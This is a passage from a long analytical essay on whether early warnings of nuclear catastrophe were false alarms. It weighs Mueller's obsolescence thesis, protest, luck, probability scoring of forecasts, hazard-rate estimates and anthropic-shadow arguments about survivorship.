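The Korean War is important to Mueller's case because Stalin at least allowed North Korea to invade the South in 1950, even though the United States had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. Lebow and Stein add that he expected the Americans to stay out and quickly signalled interest in a ceasefire when they did not. He clearly feared a war with the United States, but it is uncertain how much of that fear was about the bomb. A Soviet diplomat later told Lebow and Stein that Stalin thought even a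 few atomic bombs on Moscow could end communist rule.

Mueller compared a nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and another conventional world war to a jump from the 5th. The first is more frightening, but nobody who finds life bearable would choose either. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply in the same issue, the political scientist Robert Jervis agreed that neither side had much to gain from war but called the comparison misleading. Most Germans and Japanese survived the Second World War, and the Allies won it. A nuclear war would do far more damage and spare neither side, and it could be over before anyone had time to negotiate. Leaders planning a conventional war can hope for a quick victory like Germany's in 1940 or Israel's in 1967. Jervis added that even contented states sometimes fight, because what makes one state feel secure can threaten another.

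Mueller's own evidence partly supports Jervis. He notes that American consumer spending rose by 12 per cent between 1939 and 1944, and the Second World War barely touched the American mainland. Memories of that war would therefore have restrained American leaders much less than Soviet leaders, whereas a nuclear war threatened both countries.

Mueller calls the peace "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. But a restraint can be unnecessary and still reduce the risk. Suppose that memories of the last war, contentment and fear of the bomb were independent restraints, and that each had a 1 in 5 chance of failing. War becomes possible only if all three fail, and the chance of that is

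1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125

Without the bomb, the chance would be 1 in 25, which is still low but five times as high. The restraints were probably not independent. A leader reckless enough to ignore the lessons of 1945 might also ignore the bomb, and in that case the bomb would have reduced the risk by less. Mueller allows that nuclear weapons may have been "extra insurance against unlikely calamity".

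Mueller's argument is the best support for the false-alarm reading, because it applies even if a nuclear war would have destroyed civilisation. In *Foreign Affairs*, Mueller (2018) contrasted Einstein's prediction of catastrophe with Churchill's hope that terror would produce safety, and concluded, "Both were wrong." But his argument only explains why contented governments would not choose a world war. It does not explain why an error, such as a radar station mistaking the moon for missiles, never started one.

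### Protest and the test ban

In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives the disarmament movement most of the credit for preventing nuclear war. He argues that deterrence cannot explain why nuclear powers have sometimes accepted defeat by non-nuclear countries rather than use their nuclear weapons. He also assumes that states generally use the weapons they build, but the poison gas left unused in the Second World War contradicts this. His best evidence is what officials said, often in private, about public opinion.

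Some of that evidence concerns the 1958 test moratorium. The year before, Eisenhower had told weapons scientists who wanted more tests that the country faced "an extremely difficult world opinion situation". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought that if the United States resisted the pressure for arms limits, it would lose the goodwill of its allies and the support of many Americans. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower said that tests were "not evil" and complained that people had come to believe they were. By the end of the year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing.

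Public opinion clearly influenced this decision, but opinion abroad probably mattered more than opinion at home. Graham found no domestic majority against American atmospheric tests before the moratorium. The Soviet announcement was also well timed, because Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. In August, Western and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva concluded that a test ban could be policed, which weakened a major objection to a ban.

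The Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests in 1961 despite the protests. Kennedy restarted underground tests within weeks but waited nearly eight months to resume atmospheric ones. Protest could therefore delay an elected government, but it did little to restrain the Soviet leadership, and either side could have started a nuclear war.

Wittner has better evidence in the case of the 1963 test ban treaty. In November 1962 Kennedy asked Norman Cousins of SANE to convince Khrushchev that the president sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins travelled between the two leaders and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced new talks. Bundy later wrote that world opinion was the main reason for the treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Linus Pauling most of the credit for pushing Kennedy towards it.

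Others see a smaller role for protest. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* reports two objections raised in a discussion of Wittner's book. The historian David Patterson called the movement only one of several important influences on nuclear policy. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, said that he and his colleagues responded to the movement every day but also worked to shape public opinion themselves. The Cuban missile crisis had also given Kennedy and Khrushchev their own reasons to want calmer relations.

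The treaty also came too late to explain why the crisis of 1962 ended peacefully, and it limited nuclear tests, not the use of nuclear weapons in war. *The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004) quotes Eisenhower telling officials who wanted more freedom to use the weapons that this "would raise serious political problems in view of the current state of world opinion". Bundy recalled similar reasoning about Vietnam. He thought no president could have kept his own country's support after using the bomb there.

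If Wittner is right, Einstein and Russell's warnings helped start the movement that kept them from coming true. The evidence that the movement prevented harm is much stronger for fallout than for war.

### Decisions not to use the bomb

American presidents had several chances to use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. In November 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, Truman told reporters he had not ruled out the atomic bomb and seemed to leave the decision to his commanders. He quickly backed away from these remarks. According to Jensen (2021), General Douglas MacArthur later proposed dropping a couple of dozen atomic bombs along the Chinese border to make it impassable. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, partly for defying him in public. But that month he transferred nine atomic bombs to the Air Force for possible use in the Far East, so he had not rejected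 nuclear war on principle.

Truman's main reason for not using nuclear weapons in Korea was fear of a wider war with China and the Soviet Union. The United States also had only a few hundred bombs and wanted to keep them for a possible war in Europe. Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, believed his nuclear threats had brought China to serious talks that year. Bundy concluded that the threats had barely reached the Chinese and that Stalin's death in March mattered more.

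The next crises came in the Taiwan Strait, where Communist China shelled small islands near its coast in 1954 and again in 1958. The islands were held by the Chinese Nationalists, whom the United States supported. In March 1955, during the first crisis, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else", but he never used them. Mueller cites the strategist Morton Halperin's view that American air and naval superiority did more to settle that crisis than nuclear threats. In 1958 Air Force plans assumed that nuclear strikes would come early in any fighting, but Eisenhower told commanders to rely on conventional weapons first. American warships then helped the Nationalists break the blockade of the islands with supply convoys, so he never had to decide whether to go further.

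China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain these decisions. Fear of Soviet retaliation might explain them, because China and the Soviet Union were allies, and in September 1958 Khrushchev warned Eisenhower that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. Eisenhower also came to reject proposals for limited nuclear war because he doubted that such a war would stay limited. Because the presidents had practical reasons to hold back, their decisions are weak evidence for a nuclear taboo in the 1950s.

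Individual choices mattered, since MacArthur faced the same enemy as Truman and apparently wanted to use the bomb. If Truman and Eisenhower held back because they expected a small nuclear war to become a general one, they shared much of Einstein and Russell's fear, and their restraint partly vindicates the warnings.

### Luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that some nuclear crises ended well because of things outside anyone's control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he warns that people who overlook this become overconfident about managing the next crisis. During the Cuban crisis, Dean Acheson advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites. He later put the peaceful outcome down to "plain dumb luck", and McNamara also came to credit luck.

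The claim that luck prevented a war means that a small change in something nobody controlled, such as which submarine Vasili Arkhipov sailed on, would probably have caused one. When Kennedy learned that a U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace, he remarked that there was "always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word". Neither his skill nor Khrushchev's determined what the pilots who flew to meet the plane would do.

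Someone who thinks the safeguards were strong can reply that another officer would have calmed the submarine's captain, but nobody can test that. Luck also explains the peace only to the extent that war was likely. If Kennedy's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance of war was right, peace was still twice as likely as war, and if the chance was 1 in 100, peace required almost no luck. The near misses do not establish how likely war was.

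If Pelopidas is right, the early warnings were justified because the danger was real, but the generation that received them deserves little credit for surviving. A government that thinks Kennedy's skill prevented nuclear war in 1962 may also be more willing to risk another crisis than one that thinks he was lucky. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, includes overconfidence among the biases that challenge the assumption that nuclear-armed leaders will act rationally.

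### How far the evidence can separate them

The best way to decide between Mueller and Jervis would be to find out what kind of war Kennedy and Khrushchev feared in 1962. McNamara testified that Kennedy worried mainly about a conventional war. Other advisers said they, and probably Kennedy, had nuclear war at the back of their minds. McNamara admitted he did not know how anyone would have stopped a conventional war from escalating. Lebow and Stein found no evidence of which kind of war Khrushchev thought more likely. Kennedy and Khrushchev may never have separated their fear of conventional war from their fear of nuclear war.

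Comparisons with other countries help only a little. Mueller points out that France and Germany, after fighting each other for centuries, have lived in peace since 1945, as have Spain and Italy, which have no nuclear weapons. But most of Western Europe was allied with the United States against a common enemy. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakens the broader claim that large wars between industrial states are disappearing. Russia and NATO have avoided open war over Ukraine, as nuclear deterrence theory would predict, but fear of a huge conventional war would have the same effect.

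Bennett suggests comparing crises in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons with crises in which they could have considered using them but never seriously did. If leaders seriously considered the bomb only when they could not get what they wanted by other means, the restraint of the 1950s would look less like principle. Such a study would need the private records of several governments, and the Soviet and Chinese records are much less complete than the American ones.

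Deterrence, contentment and memories of 1945 all help to explain why neither government chose to attack, though the evidence does not show how much each contributed. None of them could reliably prevent a war that began with a false warning or an unauthorised shot. Preventing that kind of war depended on safety devices, the judgement of officers and pilots, and luck. A person can therefore accept nearly all of Mueller's account of why leaders did not want a war and still believe that humanity narrowly escaped one.

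## How to score a warning when the catastrophe does not come

In December 1960, C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that they had to choose between a risk and a certainty. The risk was in limiting nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them. His speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, described the certainty that would follow if governments reached no agreement: "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

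The natural reading of this forecast is that a nuclear bomb would explode outside a test by the end of 1970. Tests can't count, because bombs had already been going off at test sites for fifteen years. The explosion need not be part of a war, because Snow expected the explosions to come "through accident, or folly, or madness" and thought the motives did not matter. The closest candidate is the B-52 crash in Greenland in January 1968, when the conventional explosives in the aircraft's hydrogen bombs blew up and scattered plutonium over the ice. The crash caused no nuclear explosion, and none is known to have happened outside a test anywhere in those ten years.

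Snow also said his "certainty" applied only if there was no test agreement, the arms race sped up and more countries joined it. Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, lists it among failed nuclear forecasts but leaves out this condition. Less than three years after the speech, the test ban treaty stopped some tests and allowed others, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the condition held.

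### Scoring a probability

Weather forecasters had to deal with this kind of problem every day. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that forecasters could get better marks by predicting something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would remove the temptation. For a single event that either happens or doesn't, the usual modern version is

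Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier added up the errors for both outcomes, so his own scale runs to 2.) The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit to the statistician I. J. Good. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The table shows both scores for an event that did not occur, using natural logarithms.

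| Forecast probability of the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The two scores differ most for forecasts near certainty. The Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 99 per cent as for one of 100 per cent, but the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called an event certain and was wrong, and no later forecasts can offset it.

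Both rules are "proper", which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define as giving forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. For the Brier score, suppose someone believes the probability is q but announces p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

They cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only if p equals q. A campaigner who privately thinks the chance of war is 20 per cent, but says 90 per cent to get people's attention, should expect to score 0.49 worse than if they had said 20 per cent.

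Scores become informative over a series of forecasts. Brier gave the example of ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who had said "30 per cent" every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster had shown some skill. We can't get such a series for full-scale nuclear war.

With only one outcome, it is useful to compare the probabilities that different forecasts gave it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of war over Cuba was 1 in 3 or 1 in 100, roughly the figures Kennedy and Bundy gave. The higher figure implies a 67 per cent chance of peace, and the lower a 99 per cent chance. Learning that the crisis ended peacefully should reduce their confidence in the higher figure only from 50 per cent to 40 per cent. If the two figures were instead 99 in 100 and 1 in 100, it should fall from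 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

So Snow's forecast was much easier to discredit than Kennedy's. Even if "certainty" meant only a 99 per cent chance of an explosion within ten years, the yearly chance would have had to be about 37 per cent. Snow gave no reason to expect a rate that high. He argued, much as Russell did about accidental war, that if enough states made enough weapons, some were bound to blow up eventually, but that doesn't imply an explosion within ten years.

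### What 81 years without nuclear war show

The hazard rate of nuclear war is the probability that one happens in a given year, given that none has happened before. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of going n years without a nuclear war is (1 − h)^n, the same formula Ord uses in his estimate of natural risk.

| Hazard rate | Chance of no war in the 18 years from 1945 to 1963 | Chance of no war in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 |
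|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 92% |
| 1% | 83% | 44% |
| 5% | 40% | 1.6% |

The long peace is strong evidence against a constant yearly risk of 5 per cent, but weak evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, because it is only about twice as probable at the lower rate. Someone who began by giving each of the three rates a probability of one third should now give about 67 per cent to the lowest, 32 per cent to the middle one and 1 per cent to the highest. The usual statistical convention is to reject a hypothesis that gave the evidence less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, 81 years of peace rule out constant rates above about 3.6 per cent.

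That is consistent with a great deal of danger. A yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century, yet it would not take unusual luck to go 81 years without one. Mueller's argument that "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated" is a fair challenge to Snow, but not to someone who thought the risk was 1 per cent a year.

The annual risk of nuclear war has probably not been constant, and the view that humanity survived a turning point requires it to have fallen. Suppose it was 5 per cent until 1963 and 0.1 per cent afterwards. The chance of no nuclear war by now would then be about 37 per cent. The sixty-odd years without nuclear war since the test ban are good evidence that the average risk in those years was not very high, but they show almost nothing about the danger in 1962. The only evidence about that earlier danger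 is that the eighteen years up to 1963 passed without nuclear war, which had a 40 per cent chance of happening even at a 5 per cent annual risk. These calculations also assume that survivors can treat their survival as ordinary evidence, which is disputed among philosophers.

### How long a peace must last

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset has tested whether the period since the Second World War is peaceful enough to need a special explanation. He used a simple model from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who studied wars in the first half of the twentieth century. In Richardson's model, wars break out at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a power law, a distribution with many small wars and a very few enormous ones. Because neither the rate nor the distribution changes over time, any quiet period in the model is due to chance.

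In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter by battle deaths. Large wars began about every 6.2 years up to 1939 and about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see how unusual this was, he kept the wars' start dates and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. Most of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the real one after 1940.

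He then asked when the pattern would stop looking like chance. If large wars continued at the slower postwar pace, it would take about a hundred years from 2003 for 95 per cent of the simulated histories to be bloodier than the real one. Even with no large wars, that point would come only a few decades sooner. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said a model that included who fought whom, and why, might shorten the wait.

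An earlier version, *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), states in its summary that the models suggest the likelihood of a large war has not changed in 200 years. That claim is too strong, because large wars began half as often after 1940 as before it, and the test would need another century to tell whether such a drop is real. It therefore can't show that nothing changed. In the later work, Clauset accepts that a change may have occurred, so long as it was not dramatic.

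Clauset's data also concern battle deaths in all wars between states, not nuclear war, but they bear on Mueller's claim that great-power war had become obsolete. In Clauset's model, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War occurs about once every 161 years, so 81 years without another have a probability of roughly 60 per cent even if nothing changed in 1945. The length of the peace therefore doesn't establish Mueller's claim, and he needs his evidence about what leaders wanted.

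### Conditions, and warnings that people heed

Many of the early warnings had the form "unless people do X, Y will happen". The fair way to score such a forecast is to treat it like a bet that is called off if people do X, so that the forecaster earns neither blame nor credit. If people don't do X, the forecaster gets an ordinary score based on whether Y happens.

Russell's warning is an unusually good test case. In an essay that Mueller dates to 1951 and UnHerd (2021) to 1950, he wrote that one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. That amounts to forecasting a catastrophe by 2000 if there was no world government. No world government formed and no such catastrophe occurred, so the forecast was wrong.

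He had added an exception in case "something quite unforeseeable" occurred. Bernard Brodie had described in 1946 how deterrence could work, so it is hard to defend the forecast by calling decades of deterrence unforeseeable. If an exception covers anything the forecaster failed to expect, no outcome can count against the forecast.

A warning can also fail to come true because people listened to it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it is about. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialist campaigners spread the idea, workers formed unions partly in response, and the unions slowed or stopped the process Marx had described. In 1948 Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", the counterpart of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a false belief and so make it true.

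It is legitimate to defend a warning by arguing that it prevented the disaster, but people can abuse this defence by treating the absence of a disaster as proof that the warning worked. Anyone who uses it should be able to show that particular people acted because of the warning and that their actions reduced the danger. They also need evidence, apart from the warning itself, that the disaster would have been likely without those actions.

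The campaign against fallout meets this standard fairly well. The case is weaker for warnings about nuclear war, because the two sides disagree about how likely war would have been without them. Warnings could also have made war more likely. If the American government had accepted Russell's argument for an ultimatum in 1948, fear of a future nuclear war might have caused an early one.

### Almost right

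The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them for probabilities and, once the outcomes were known, asked what they had learned. Those who had been confidently wrong usually changed their minds less than they should have, given their own earlier reasoning. They said that the conditions for their forecast had not been met, that the event had nearly happened or that it was still coming. Some said they had made the right mistake, because overrating the danger was safer than underrating it.

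People defend the atomic scientists in all of these ways. They say that the test ban changed the conditions, that the submarine B-59 almost fired its torpedo, that the war may still come, and that it was better to be too frightened than too calm. Tetlock did not think such defences were always false, but he was suspicious because experts used them selectively. The title of his 1998 paper on the subject includes the phrase "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". People whose forecasts had succeeded showed little interest in how easily they could have failed.

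The remedy is to treat near misses the same way for both sides. If the events aboard B-59 make Snow's forecast less foolish than it looks, they also make the forecasts of people who expected peace less impressive. They don't change either side's score, which depends on what happened, but they should inform an estimate of the underlying risk.

The argument that overrating the danger was the safer mistake is about how people should act, not how accurate their warnings were. A government may sensibly prepare for a war it thinks has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and a campaigner can warn of that war without overstating the chance. Exaggeration also does harm. Mueller estimates that the United States spent between 5 and 10 trillion dollars on its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, and he blames fear of proliferation for the Iraq war of 2003. But Einstein and Russell can hardly be blamed for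 the arsenal, since they spent years trying to stop governments from building nuclear weapons.

In *Pessimism and Nostalgia in the Second Nuclear Age* (2019), the political scientist Christopher Fettweis reports that experts predicted a rapid spread of nuclear weapons, regional nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism for the years after the Cold War. John Mearsheimer expected nuclear weapons to spread in Europe. Graham Allison warned in 2004 that if the world accepted North Korea as a nuclear state, South Korea and Japan would build arsenals by the end of the decade. By Fettweis's count, nine states had nuclear weapons in both 1990 and 2017, with North Korea replacing South Africa, while the number of warheads fell from about 59,500 to about 14,900.

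He attributes the persistent gloom to memory. People feel present fears more strongly than remembered ones, forget unpleasant details and know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so the past seems safer than it was. Einstein and Russell could also have felt the fears of their own time most strongly. But their critics are influenced by knowing the outcome, because someone who knows that the Cuban crisis ended peacefully will find it hard to appreciate how uncertain it was.

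Fettweis therefore offers little support for the view that the early alarm was false. He thinks the Cold War was much more dangerous than the years that followed, and he doubts the threat of nuclear terrorism partly because there have been no known close calls, but the early nuclear age had several. Some of his case for optimism is also out of date. He described China's arsenal as essentially unchanged, and it has since more than doubled.

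### Scoring the parts separately

A warning can be right about how a danger works and wrong about when it will arrive, so it is fairer to score its parts separately than to give a single verdict. The four parts are the probability (with any condition attached), the deadline, how the disaster was supposed to come about, and the remedy. The scorer should settle what each part means before looking at the outcome.

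| Warning | Probability | Deadline | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960 | Certain without a test agreement: very bad, or void because of the 1963 treaty | End of 1970: missed | Accident or madness as more states get the bomb: partly right | Arms limits, starting with tests: partly adopted |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Extinction possible in a world war: no score, because no such war came | None | Fallout: mostly wrong | Renouncing war: not adopted, no catastrophe so far |
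| "One world or none", from 1945 | Ruin almost certain without a world authority: bad wherever a date allows a score | Usually "soon"; 2000 in Russell's version: missed | No lasting secret and no defence: right. All-out war between sovereign states: wrong so far | World authority: not adopted, no catastrophe so far |

The condition in Snow's forecast is the hardest part to judge. If it is read strictly, the treaty makes the forecast void. But the treaty can't explain why no bomb went off by accident, since it had nothing to do with the safety switches in American bombers, and France and China refused to sign it. The American stockpile also kept growing until 1967. Snow based his forecast on the number of weapons and of states that owned them, so his reasoning did badly even if the forecast is technically void.

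Snow's smaller predictions did better. He expected China and several other states to have a stock of bombs within six years. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, but by Fettweis's list only France and China joined the nuclear powers in the 1960s, and France had tested before Snow spoke. John F. Kennedy was much less accurate, and Mueller quotes him as predicting during the 1960 campaign that there might be "ten, 15, or 20" nuclear-capable countries by the next election. Snow judged well what physicists could build but misjudged what governments and officers would do with the results, as did many who argued for "one world or none".

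The Manifesto cautiously made its central claim conditional on a nuclear war, so the absence of one neither refutes the claim nor counts as a success for its signatories. Only the science of fallout, fire and famine can test the claim, and a nuclear war in 1955 would very probably have left survivors. The advice to renounce war is easier to judge. States have kept fighting wars for seventy-one years without destroying humanity, so universal renunciation was not necessary for human survival over that period, though it might be over a longer one.

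The warning "one world or none" is the clearest failure, because its advocates named a remedy, governments rejected it, and the predicted ruin did not follow. Anyone who uses past alarms to judge present ones, as MacAskill recommends, should count it, but not dozens of times. Einstein, Russell, Cousins and many others were forecasting the same war, so its absence is closer to one observation than to many independent errors. A fair record should also include failed reassurances, such as General Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union would need at least 20 years to build a bomb.

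## Whether survivors can judge the danger they survived

Anyone who looks back on the early nuclear age will find that humanity survived it, however dangerous it was. If a war in 1962 had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to look back. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that people can learn little about a past danger of extinction from having survived it. If that is right, the 81 years without nuclear war may be weaker evidence against Einstein and Russell's warnings than they seem.

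An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only those in a position to observe it can collect it. Ordinary survivorship bias is the mistake of treating survivors as typical of a larger group. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) gives the example of David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, because the same is true of every living centenarian. He could correct the mistake by looking up people who ate the same food and died young. Nobody could correct for human extinction this way, because no one would be left to collect the evidence.

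Thomas then supposes that David had instead chosen ten people at random in their youth, and that all ten had reached 100. Their survival would be good evidence for the diet. David ends up with ten healthy centenarians in both cases, but only in the second could the diet have affected that result.

### What survivors find in their past

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, proposed a simple model of the bias, which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed further. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. The period passes without a catastrophe with probability 1 − P. It includes a catastrophe that leaves survivors with probability PQ. In the remaining cases nobody is left, so the chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is

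PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Their example is a volcanic eruption as large as that of Toba in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Then P is 0.5, Q is 0.1, and the formula gives

0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

The true chance of the catastrophe is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from the record, and this ratio grows without limit as Q, the chance of surviving the catastrophe, approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the region of unobservable catastrophes the "anthropic shadow".

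Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if some cosmic accident typically sterilised a neighbourhood like ours every 10,000 years, people would still find themselves on a planet that had been lucky so far. They avoided this bias by using data on when planets form. If such accidents were common, most intelligent species would have arisen on planets older than the Earth. They added that their result does not cover nuclear annihilation. The method cannot be applied to nuclear war because we know of no other planet with nuclear weapons.

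### Wars that would leave people to remember them

Ćirković and colleagues list nuclear war among the threats to humanity's existence, but they model natural disasters. Applying their formula to nuclear war requires a value for Q, the chance that somebody survives to study the record.

A war that killed half of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. Q would then be 1, the formula would reduce to P, and there would be no bias at all. If a war was certain to kill everyone, Q would be 0 and no survivor could ever find one in the past. The table covers the range between these extremes. Its third column assumes that a war had a 50 per cent chance of happening. The last column applies the formula year by year, with a constant hazard rate h of 5 per cent, to give the chance that survivors find 81 years without a war:

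[(1 − h) / (1 − h + hQ)]^81

| What a nuclear war would do | Q | Chance that survivors find a war in their past | Chance that survivors find 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill half of humanity | 1 | 50% | 1.6% |
| Kill everyone with a 2% chance | 0.98 | 49% | 1.7% |
| Kill everyone with a 7% chance | 0.93 | 48% | 2.1% |
| Kill everyone with a 50% chance | 0.5 | 33% | 12% |
| Kill everyone with a 90% chance | 0.1 | 9% | 65% |
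| Kill everyone for certain | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The rows for 2 and 7 per cent roughly match the views of the superforecasters and nuclear specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The selection effect hardly matters at those values. So even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow argument in full should reject a constant yearly risk of 5 per cent, unless they also think that a war would probably have killed everyone. The research on fallout, soot and famine makes that hard to believe, especially for the weapons of 1962.

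One might instead count the people who could look back on the war. A war that killed half of humanity would halve that number. This would make the bias larger, as if Q were 0.5, but the bias would shrink as the population recovered. The world's population in 1900 was about half that of 1962, so it took only about sixty years to double.

### The firing squad

The formula shows what survivors would find if they knew P. The dispute is over what they should conclude about P when they don't know it, which the formula does not settle.

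The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner in front of a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. They all fire and miss. The prisoner could say that if they hadn't missed, he would not be there to wonder about it. Leslie thought this was no reason to stop wondering, because the prisoner has excellent grounds to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a marksman who is trying to hit the prisoner misses one time in ten. The chance that fifty such marksmen all miss is 1 in 10^50, but it is close to 1 if they agreed to miss. Even if the prisoner had put the chance of such an agreement at one in a million, he should now be almost sure of it. He could not have observed his own death, but that changes neither probability.

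Survival is much weaker evidence about the Cold War. If the Cuban missile crisis had a 1 in 3 chance of killing everyone, humanity was like a prisoner facing one marksman who misses two times out of three. A prisoner who survives should think it a little more likely that the marksman was a poor shot or never meant to hit him, but he doesn't need a conspiracy to explain his survival.

Someone who defends the shadow needs to identify a relevant difference between the prisoner and humanity. One possible difference is that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could decide in advance how he would interpret a miss. The forum post *Anthropically Blind* argues that the shadow is inconsistent on reflection, because a person who thinks ahead would want to treat survival as evidence and should not refuse to do so afterwards. A commenter on the post admits that this argument technically doesn't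 work for the Cold War if it happened before they were born. Most people alive today were born after 1962, so the case against the shadow needs an argument that also applies to them.

### The same record seen from Mars

Thomas imagines an Earth with a single inhabitant in each generation and a chance P of a huge eruption before each generation. Jack, who lives after many generations, knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to estimate how often they happen. Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars, which faces no such danger. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered that the Earth was dead.

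Yet Jack and Jill can share all their evidence about the eruptions, including the fact that Jack is alive. The only relevant thing Jack knows and Jill doesn't is "I am Jack", and Thomas sees no way for that to bear on the frequency of eruptions. If Jill should conclude from a quiet record that eruptions are rare, so should Jack. By the same reasoning, a Martian historian who read about the Cuban crisis and a student on Earth born in 2005 should draw the same conclusion from humanity's survival.

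Thomas accepts that survivors of a known 50 per cent risk would find catastrophes in only about 9 per cent of past periods. His objection is to running the inference backwards, from a record of 9 per cent to a true risk of 50 per cent. Suppose there have been n periods and k catastrophes, and humanity survived them all. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k catastrophes among n periods, the probability of this history is

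C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last term, Q^k, does not contain P, so it does not affect a comparison between hypotheses about P. The other terms are those for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, so the best-fitting value of P is k/n. Ćirković and colleagues use the same expression for a series of disasters, though they stress how biased the survivors' records will be.

An example with two catastrophes in 22 periods, a rate of 1 in 11, and Q still at 0.1 shows why the bias disappears. If the true rate were 1 in 2, humanity would have had about a 2 in a million chance of surviving all 22 periods. At 1 in 11, the chance would have been about 15 per cent. Survival alone therefore favours the lower rate very strongly. The two catastrophes then raise the estimate again, because survivors at the lower rate would expect to find fewer. Overall, the history is still about 5,000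 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 11 as at 1 in 2. Thomas thinks that believers in the shadow notice the upward adjustment but forget how improbable their survival would have been at the higher rate.

The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow*, by Toby Crisford, reaches the same result using hypothetical catastrophes that change the colour of the sky. People who see an unchanged sky have one reason to think catastrophes are rare and another to think they are more common than the record suggests. These reasons cancel exactly, so people can rely on the record alone.

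Eli Rose (2024) opened a forum discussion of Thomas's paper with a post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In that discussion, Will Howard offered a counterexample and then withdrew it. He imagined a game in which players draw balls from a jar and a red ball kills them. After many rounds, survivors choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. Howard thought that players who had risked their lives in the earlier rounds should ignore their results, because every survivor had drawn only safe balls, while players who had practised without risk should trust theirs. After simulating the game, he accepted that both groups should learn from their draws in the same way. Safer jars leave more survivors, which exactly offsets the bias that worried him.

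The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different difficulty in that discussion. Most planets cannot support life, and people do not infer that habitable planets are common just because they live on one. He asked why their survival should be any more informative. Philip Trammell, another participant, replied that a long history of survival is evidence about the Earth, not about other planets. By the same reasoning, people can infer something about how deadly their own Cold War was, but not that civilisations with nuclear weapons usually survive.

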